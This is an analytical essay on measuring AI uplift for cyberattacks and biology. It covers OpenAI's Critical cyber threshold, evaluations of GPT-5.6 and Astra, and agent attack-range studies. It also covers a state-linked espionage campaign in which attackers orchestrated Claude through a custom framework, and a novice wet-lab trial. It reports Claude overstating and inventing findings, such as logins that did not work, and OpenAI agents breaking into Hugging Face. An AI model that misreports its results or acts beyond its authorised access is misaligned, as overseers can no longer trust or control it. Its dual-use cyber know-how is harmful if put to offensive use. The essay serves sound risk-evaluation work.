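In the online shop, the plan listed the relevant parts of the network and the rough order in which to approach them. With it, o3 and o4-mini reached the web server, but they couldn't take control of it until they had the code, so not knowing what to do next was only part of their problem.

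The older models struggled with the shop even when they had the code, which they didn't always read properly. OpenAI credits the newer models' success to better use of tools and closer attention to the goal. An accomplice's help only matters if the model can use it, so a new model may be more dangerous with the same accomplice even if it still can't do the accomplice's step itself.

OpenAI concluded that the models did not pose a "high autonomous operations risk" because neither could solve the ranges without solver code. This is a reasonable conclusion about autonomy, although 30 failures only rule out success rates above about 12% by the standard in the previous section. The failures are weaker evidence about misuse, since an attacker who could write the missing code would have had a model capable of doing the rest. The misuse risk is less worrying if the code contained nearly all the difficult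 parts, because the person who wrote it would hardly have needed the model.

The card also reports that Pattern Labs, a security company, concluded that o3 would provide only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. Pattern Labs inferred this from challenges that o3 attempted alone. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It sometimes treated a minor setback as a serious failure and abandoned a sound plan, a mistake that a moderately skilled operator might well notice.

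### What High and Critical require

According to OpenAI figures in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, the second-highest level in its safety policy. In 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking as High in cybersecurity.

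Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use. The framework introduces these two routes with the word "including", so they appear to be examples. A model that leaves one step of an operation to a person could also qualify, if it removes whatever had kept such people from attacking more often.

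There are also two ways to reach the Critical level. In the first, a "tool-augmented model" finds and develops working zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. It must do this "without human intervention", for flaws of every severity and in many hardened critical systems. In the second, the model devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal".

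Under the first route, tools count towards the model's capability but human help does not. A model that needs an expert for one step doesn't qualify under this route, however good it is at the other steps, and a model that needs a plan like the one OpenAI gave o3 doesn't qualify under the second. A second AI model that performed the missing step might count as a tool, but the wording is unclear.

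In the same framework, a model reaches Critical for biology if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the work with suitable equipment and no human intervention. The first criterion counts what an expert and a model can do together, and the cyber definition has no equivalent.

If a model is classified as High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it and security controls during development. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

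### GPT-5.6 and the missing exploit

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) places three models at High, below Critical. The strongest is Sol, and the smaller two are Terra and Luna. According to the card, Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits", but in testing they could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end.

The main evidence is an internal test called VulnLMP. OpenAI gave Sol widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, and a scaffold that could keep many lines of investigation going for days. A separate verifier checked the results so that an ordinary crash would not count as a security breach. Sol ran research campaigns lasting several days, explained the causes of crashes and found credible flaws in hardened software. In some cases it gained a degree of control that could form part of an exploit, including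 with one flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to use to crash the program. Sol never independently produced a complete working exploit.

OpenAI said the main bottleneck was "exploit development judgement", not breadth of search. Sol had trouble deciding which leads deserved more work, turning crashes into something an attacker could control, and discarding bugs that would never lead to an exploit. OpenAI treated the test as important evidence that Sol was at the High level, and also as evidence that it had not reached Critical.

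Results from two outside evaluators are consistent with this. Irregular, a security research company, tested Sol on 197 challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, and the flaws it found included serious ones in widely used systems. It solved none of the nine hardest challenges, though nine failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as one in three. Irregular also found that Sol was weak at coordinating attacks, carrying them out and keeping them hidden. Sol did better in AISI's tests on simulated corporate networks, which had weak defences.

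An experienced exploit developer could supply judgement about which leads to pursue, but the card's account of cyber capabilities reports no test of skilled operators working with Sol. OpenAI describes the VulnLMP campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time", but doesn't explain how much of that direction came from people. If software redirected the work, the test provides little evidence about experts, but if experts were already doing so, the failure is better evidence that expert help would not have been enough.

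OpenAI ran tests that began partway through the chain. ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, gives the agent a known flaw and an input that already triggers it, then asks for a working exploit. SEC-bench Pro tests only the discovery of flaws. ExploitBench starts from 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and gives partial credit for each of 16 stages of control, up to running the attacker's own code. OpenAI reports all three for information and ties none of them to a capability threshold. The tests compare models with one another, and Sol led its family on ExploitGym. None of them measures how much a person's help adds.

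The same card does consider complementary skills in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluated Sol, concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. The corresponding question for cybersecurity is how much Sol would help people who develop exploits and have good judgement but too little time to search large programs for flaws. An experiment could compare how many working exploits these developers produce with and without the model in the same number of weeks.

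### Should human help count?

The case for leaving out human help starts from the purpose of the Critical level. OpenAI reserves that level for a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent, and in cybersecurity it is particularly concerned that one actor, working alone, could cause a catastrophe. Skilled teams already break into hardened systems, so a model that makes them faster adds to an existing threat, which is what High describes. Needing an expert also limits the scale of attacks, because few people can do this work and each can supervise only so many campaigns. An autonomous model removes that limit, because anyone who obtains it can run as many copies as they can afford.

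OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models with safeguards that block potentially harmful cyber requests, and it limited the most sensitive abilities to defenders it had vetted. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that safeguards can interrupt the chain at several points. The argument for release therefore rested partly on these safeguards, and the models' failure to build complete exploits mattered mainly for deciding whether the extra requirements of the Critical level applied.

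A working exploit does the same damage whether a model or a person made the last decision. Suppose an expert who could develop one exploit in a given time can now develop twenty by choosing among a model's leads. Together, the expert and the model might meet every part of the Critical definition except "without human intervention". The model would still be rated High, and the framework would not require OpenAI to add Critical-level safeguards while developing it. Those safeguards would help against an employee who misused the model or an attacker who stole it, either of whom might have the skill to choose among its leads.

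OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy, describes cyber risk more broadly. It includes lowering barriers for malicious actors and increasing the damage they can do, neither of which requires a model that works alone.

The objection is stronger against the boundary between the two levels than against OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.6. On the evidence OpenAI published, Sol did not meet the definition. A high threshold for autonomy doesn't tell us whether Sol and a good exploit developer together would have been as dangerous as a model that did meet it, which is an empirical question. The number twenty in the example is invented, and if the real number were two, OpenAI's distinction would look sensible.

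### How Astra came to be classed as Critical

Within two months, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next major model, Astra, which was still in development. It announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days.

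OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. It introduced stricter security controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. This is a better response to uncertainty than relying on one remaining failure to argue that the model is below the threshold. It also fits AISI's advice about results near a threshold, because OpenAI acted once it could no longer argue that Astra lacked the capability.

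On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. It cited that evidence as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training, along with a July incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was rewriting its safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still working on the new version eleven days after saying it could not rule that level out.

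On 1 September, OpenAI formally announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evidence and tests had convinced it that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company said that "with the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working exploits "without a person guiding each step". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI planned to release the model soon but restrict its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

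"Without a person guiding each step" is looser than "without human intervention". A model that an expert redirects once a day would meet the first description but not the second. OpenAI may just have been putting its definition in plainer language. If it was applying the looser test, the Critical level now covers some models that need occasional help, which would partly answer the objection. It would still exclude a model that relies on an expert to finish every exploit. In its phrase about tools and access, OpenAI also acknowledges that somebody else may provide the conditions in which the model succeeds.

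The announcement that placed Astra at Critical came only 54 days after the card that placed Sol below that level, so the earlier finding described OpenAI's best system only briefly. Astra's classification doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.6, because they are different models.

### Progress on "The Last Ones"

AISI's results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, show a similar pace over several months. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to OpenAI, AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10.

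Ten attempts each are too few to establish a difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol is uncertain, since two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The evidence that models went from stopping halfway to sometimes finishing is much stronger. If a developer had argued in February that the best models got only halfway through such an attack, the argument would have remained sound for about two months.

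Sol never completed the attack on another range of this kind, "Doing Life", but it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 got that far once. AISI considers the two ranges about equally difficult overall, although the machines in "Doing Life" are better protected. A pass-or-fail score would record ten failures for each model, but an attacker who could do the last two steps would find Sol more useful.

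These results also depend on the network access AISI supplied. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone had directed it to attack. Getting access is an earlier step in a real attack, so even the success rate of 7 out of 10 was measured with one step provided. AISI also cautions that its ranges are smaller and simpler than real corporate networks. Finishing one falls far short of meeting the Critical definition, which concerns hardened targets.

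### Failing a step or never reaching it

A record of failed attacks can also be misleading about the steps an agent never reached. If an agent stops at the third step, its ability at the tenth hasn't been tested, so a developer can't conclude from the result that it is unable to do the tenth.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built security tasks that separate these cases. Their main task is meant to test whether an agent can retain and reuse information. The agent has to discover a piece of information, complete a series of other actions and then use the information to finish. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs. It found the information in 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of those, so nine of its ten failures came from not finding the information rather than from failing to retain or reuse it.

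The transcripts suggested that the agent was trying to connect to the wrong kind of service. To test this, the team ran the task again in 92 new versions of the environment. In one set of runs, the agent received a short message explaining which services used which type of connection, and in another it received a message of the same length with no useful content. After technical faults, 87 matched pairs remained. The agent found the information in 65.5% of the runs with the empty message and 95.4% of the runs with the useful one, and its overall success rate rose from 64.4% to 94.3%.

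Once Gemini 2.5 Flash had the information, it succeeded 97.6% of the time. The rate was similar with and without help. Of the runs that got that far, 86 of the 88 that received help succeeded, as did 63 of the 65 that received no message. In this test, then, the success rate of the unaided runs was a good guide to how the agent would do when somebody else got it past the obstacle. This may not be true in other tests, because runs that pass a difficult step unaided may be unusual, perhaps because the agent happened to choose a good approach early on.

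The same experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had the opposite result. The model found the information in 98.9% of runs with the empty message but only 79.1% with the useful one. Once it had found the information, it finished the task 36.1% of the time. Its overall success rate was also lower with the useful message (30.8% against 44.0%), though that difference could be chance. The hint removed the older model's bottleneck but did not help the newer model, whose bottleneck came later in the task.

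Shao and colleagues did not establish why the newer model failed later. The cause may be their limit of 1,024 output tokens (short pieces of text) per response, which could cut off a model that reasons at length. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with Cybench, where o1-preview often returned nothing until they raised its limit from 2,000 tokens to 32,768. If the limit caused the failures, METR would call them spurious. Whatever the cause, evaluators can't assume that help which worked for one model will have the same effect on the next.

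In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of simulated attacks. They built 1,148 networks in which an agent must break into three machines, each reachable only from the one before. They gave the agents three levels of information. The lowest level was the address of the first machine and the goal. The next added a map of the network, and the highest also added the services on each target, their publicly known flaws and any login details required.

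| Model | Finished with address and goal only | Finished with a map as well | Finished with full information | Entered first machine with full information | Finished, of those that entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% | 57.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% | 44.3% | 53.0% |

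Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between a quarter and a half of the agents that got into the first machine failed later. The first machine was still the hardest single stage. Kimi K3 passed it 74% of the time and passed each of the other two about 87% of the time when it reached them. If a helper had supplied access to the first machine, Luna might have finished about 53% of its attacks instead of 23.5%. The 53% estimate is probably too high, because the runs that got in unaided were more likely to be on the easier networks. Luna's measured scores may be too low, because refusals counted as failures and each model had only one attempt per network in each condition.

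Information made a larger difference than the choice of model. Full information raised Luna's success rate about fivefold and Kimi K3's three- to fourfold, while a map alone added only a few percentage points. With full information, Luna, the weakest of the four models, finished more attacks than Kimi K3 did with a map. Some of the gain may come from what the models had already learned about these published flaws. The agents still had to work out how to use the flaws. A person could have supplied the information without carrying out any part of the attack.

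## An espionage campaign in which people made the key decisions

In the tests described so far, evaluators decided how much help a model received, but in a real attack the attackers decide. In 2025, one group split the work of an espionage campaign between its own people and Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and published its findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group") and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

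The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per hacking campaign.

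### How the group divided the work

An operator entered a target into a software framework the group had built for the purpose. The framework broke the operation into small tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. At certain points it stopped and waited for a person.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and started the framework |
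| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings and approved the move to an attack |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested attack code | Approved the use of the code |
| Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched the data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
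| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Probably passed the access on to other teams |

In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the operator took longer to review longer jobs, the operator's share of the working time was only 3% to 5% in both examples.

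These shares don't show how much Claude needed the operators. A two-minute approval might be a formality, or it might be when an operator notices that the plan won't work. Anthropic doesn't say how often the operators rejected or changed what Claude proposed.

Claude also used standard open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, for much of the work, and the group put its own development effort into connecting them to Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. If he is right, people finished the step closest to a bottleneck before Claude received its first task.

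### Findings that Claude made up

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have logins that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to check all its results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that after Claude listed a target's systems, a person reviewed the list before Claude went on to the next step.

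Some errors would have come to light without anyone reading the output, because the framework automatically tested whether an attack would work and Claude tried out the logins it collected. A false login is easy to catch because it fails when used, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes more knowledge of the target. Anthropic gives no error rate and no example of an operator correcting a mistake, so it isn't clear how expert the reviewers had to be.

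### What a test of full autonomy would have concluded

Anthropic doesn't specify which version of Claude GTG-1002 used, so outsiders can't compare the campaign with published test results for the same model. If an evaluator had required the model to run the whole operation without people, as OpenAI's Critical level does for cyberattacks, the campaign would not have met that requirement, because people chose the targets and approved each escalation. The evaluator could have correctly reported that nobody had shown the model could run such a campaign alone, even though the group used it to break into several organisations.

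A better test would let the model continue past the points where the framework waited for approval. If the operators were mostly giving permission, the model might have completed some intrusions unaided, and a good autonomy test would have shown this. If they were catching errors that would have ruined the operation, the model would have failed without them. We can't tell which from the campaign, but evaluators could find out by running the same operation on a practice network with every request approved automatically, then with a novice reviewing the requests, and then with an expert. The differences in success would show how much the reviewers' judgement helped.

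The number of attempts would also matter. If "a handful" means five, the group succeeded against about one target in six, even with people helping. At that rate, five attempts would all fail about 40% of the time. A short evaluation of the same people, model and tools that got into real networks could easily record only failures. The group could tolerate many failures because it had about 30 targets and needed only a few of them.

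### What Anthropic observed and what it inferred

Anthropic could see the requests that reached Claude, when they arrived and what Claude produced. It also investigated the intrusions and contacted affected organisations. It inferred its estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work.

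Part of the inference rests on speed. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary originally gave the rate as thousands per second, but Anthropic corrected it the next day.) No person could type that fast, so the rate is good evidence that software sent the requests. It is weaker evidence about how much of the planning Claude did, because the framework, which people had written, also determined which task came next.

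Anthropic could directly observe only the group's use of Claude, not the hours people spent building the framework, checking results elsewhere or using the stolen data. The 10–20% figure therefore probably covers only the running of the operation, and the human share of the whole project would have been larger.

Other conclusions rest less on what Anthropic could see. The company thought the campaign "likely reflects" how attackers use other developers' models, and that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for the second claim, since Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The link to China is also an inference. Klein cited overlaps with known Chinese groups, targets that suited Chinese intelligence, and hackers who kept office hours and took a break for a Chinese holiday, but he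 held back some of the evidence.

### Doubts from security researchers

Many researchers objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* made the same criticism. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that Volexity, a security company, included such evidence in an October 2025 report on another group that it believed was using language models.

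Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to companies and research labs it had information-sharing agreements with, but didn't want to publish them. This allows some outside checking, though not by the public. Indicators could help confirm that the intrusions happened, but a reviewer would need the records of Claude's sessions to see how Claude and the operators had divided the work. On a related problem, Volexity wrote that no single piece of data can prove an attacker used a language model.

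Beaumont also argued that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he predicted that the practical effect on defenders would probably be zero. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway.

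Her question is the most important one for uplift. Scanners and password crackers automated parts of hacking long before language models, and a state-sponsored group with skilled staff could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude. Klein answered that the same work would have taken a team of about ten, and that Claude let a human operator "scale themselves fairly dramatically", though he called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". His estimate is plausible, but Anthropic published no calculation behind it. Even if it is right, a state can usually find ten hackers, so the most likely benefit was that each operator could attack more organisations. Nothing Anthropic published shows that the group reached a target it could not have reached without Claude.

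Two other doubts are weaker. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". His suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence against the account. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice, and suggested that the hackers wanted publicity. If so, their methods might be a poor guide to ordinary espionage, but her suggestion is speculative.

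In June 2026, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods. The median account used 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30, which supports Beaumont's point that the techniques were ordinary. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because its framework let Claude link the techniques and choose its next actions. They also gave the group their maximum risk score, but that is hardly independent confirmation, since they designed the score to include the model's contribution to the harm.

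The comparison also suggests that few attackers worked this way. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) had used a model to move through a victim's network.

### Whether the human share shrank in 2026

Better outside evidence came from an attack on Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered many of the attacker's files. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written scripts, from an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen information. These files make Tentler's doubt harder to sustain, because they show Claude doing similar work and didn't come from Anthropic. However, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed reports that attackers had breached them, according to SC Media.

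At the water utility, Claude recognised without prompting that one server was a gateway to industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of such equipment, so Claude supplied the specialist knowledge under the attacker's direction. The attempt to get through the gateway failed. Dragos doesn't estimate what percentage of the work was human. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attacker sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts across the whole campaign. That suggests closer supervision than in GTG-1002, where people made a handful of decisions per campaign, although prompts and decisions aren't directly comparable.

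Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the closest thing to a comparable figure. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did "nearly all of the work". That sounds like more than 80–90%, but Anthropic gives no number, and the phrase may describe only the theft that followed the break-in.

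In another case from the same report, an operation that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, a person made each targeting decision, while scheduled jobs renewed stolen access without human involvement. Across the cases, people still chose the targets, decided how to make money from the results and reviewed what the models produced. A larger human share didn't mean less harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they can't establish an average or a trend.

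In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had fully automated two stages of an attack, finding weaknesses and exploiting them. Google had discovered a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, from Coin Insider, explains that the system used several models to carry out both stages without human involvement, which Google distinguished from autonomy across a whole intrusion. The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, therefore goes further than the finding. GTG-1002 had kept a human approval between finding a weakness and using it, and the attackers using exploit_agent had dropped that step, at least for this kind of attack.

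Attackers also had less need to build their own frameworks. Anthropic found several groups using publicly available ones that reproduced much of what GTG-1002 had built for itself. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reported on an FBI alert that month, which warned that one such framework let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. In 2025, Klein had called building the framework the hardest part of the operation and the part that needed people. A year later, an attacker could download much of such a framework, so a safety argument that relied on the difficulty of building one would have become much weaker even if the models hadn't improved.

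## A laboratory trial in which novices supplied the physical work

Nearly every step of a cyberattack takes place on a computer, where a language model can act for itself. Making a biological weapon also involves laboratory work, which a text model can't do, so a person has to do it for the model. If that person has never worked in a laboratory, the bottleneck may be practical skill, such as keeping cells alive or working out why an experiment failed. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for the part of this skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down.

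In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised controlled trial to test whether large language models (LLMs) could get novices past this barrier. Chance decided who got the models, so the groups should otherwise have been alike. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or were short.

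### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 adults from the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so the group probably knew more biology than most people.

The novices were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, the best models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August, near the end of the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they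 were in.

Participants had to work without human help. Active Site blocked email and messaging, let them read online forums but not post, and taught them only safety. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and could attempt each task as many times as time allowed.

The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA), virus production and RNA measurement. Together they model the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but Active Site kept them separate and used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Hong and colleagues call cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence. The primary endpoint, the measure they had chosen in advance to judge the trial, was the share of participants who completed all three. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

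### How many participants succeeded

Four of the 77 participants who could use models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The counts for the separate tasks below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
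| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and participants with models succeeded at it about six days sooner. The difference was significant (p = 0.025) among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this is one favourable result among several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for that.

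Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate by 1.42 on a "typical" task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the core sequence as a whole (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals are wide enough that access could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The team had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the primary result, though it uses much more of the data.

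### Why the trial could have missed a gain

Active Site chose the number of participants to give the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real effect (90% power), assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. With 75 people in each group, those rates would mean about 14 completions against 30, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

At a completion rate of 6.6%, a group of that size has about five completions, and chance can easily make it two or nine. If ten people with models had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the trial's own test would have given a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant. Thirteen would have had to finish for the difference to be significant. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a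 tripling.

The tasks were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) also expected more completions than occurred, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial is reasonable evidence against an effect as large as the planners assumed, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

### Gains at single steps without a gain in the chain

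Hong and colleagues also divided every task except pipetting into smaller steps, 22 in all. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as a positive trend. However, the 21 results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

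Helping more people through one step doesn't increase the number who complete the core sequence if those extra people all stop at a later step. In this trial, many participants stopped at cloning. Only twelve people with models completed cloning, so at most twelve of them could have completed the core sequence, however much the models helped with cell culture and virus production.

The design also yields something close to an assisted success rate. Active Site supplied ready-made DNA for virus production, so participants had to succeed at cell culture, but not cloning, before attempting that task. Anyone who produced the virus had therefore completed the core sequence with the cloning done for them.

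| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed cell culture and virus production, with DNA supplied | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) |

Leaving out the cloning requirement multiplies the success rate by three and a half for people with models, but by less than two for people without. This fits the objection from outside help, which holds that a model adds more once somebody else has dealt with the step it can't help with. The numbers are too small to establish this, since chance alone would produce a gap as large as 14 against 9 about one time in five. Still, a developer who cited only the primary endpoint would miss the possibility.

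### The case that practical skill holds novices back

On its strongest reading, the trial supports a weakest-link claim about novices. In a post for METR, one of the people who ran it recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory and could use o3 and its rivals without safety filters. About 95% of them still didn't complete three separate tasks with a harmless virus. In a real project, they would also have had to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps together. If models this capable made so little difference under such favourable conditions, a developer could fairly have argued in mid-2025 that they wouldn't enable novices to make a dangerous virus.

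The participants' views suggest that they lacked something text couldn't easily provide. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the last, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

Nine novices completed the core sequence, five of them without any model, so the trial doesn't show that practical skill is an absolute barrier. These nine seem to have been a capable minority. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 2% of the internet group would have managed both, but 6.6% did. If a group recruited ten novices, each with a 5.2% chance of completing the three tasks, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. That figure assumes the ten results are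 independent and ignores the parts of a real project that the trial left out, so it shows only that a low success rate per person gives less protection against a group.

### Novices on tasks that need no manual skill

If bench work is what stops novices, models should help them more on tasks they can do entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. (This is a different team from the one behind Cybench.)

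Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons risk, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between questions with models and questions with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the long design and coding tasks. Each of these 47 worked either with models or with only the internet, and usually did one task.

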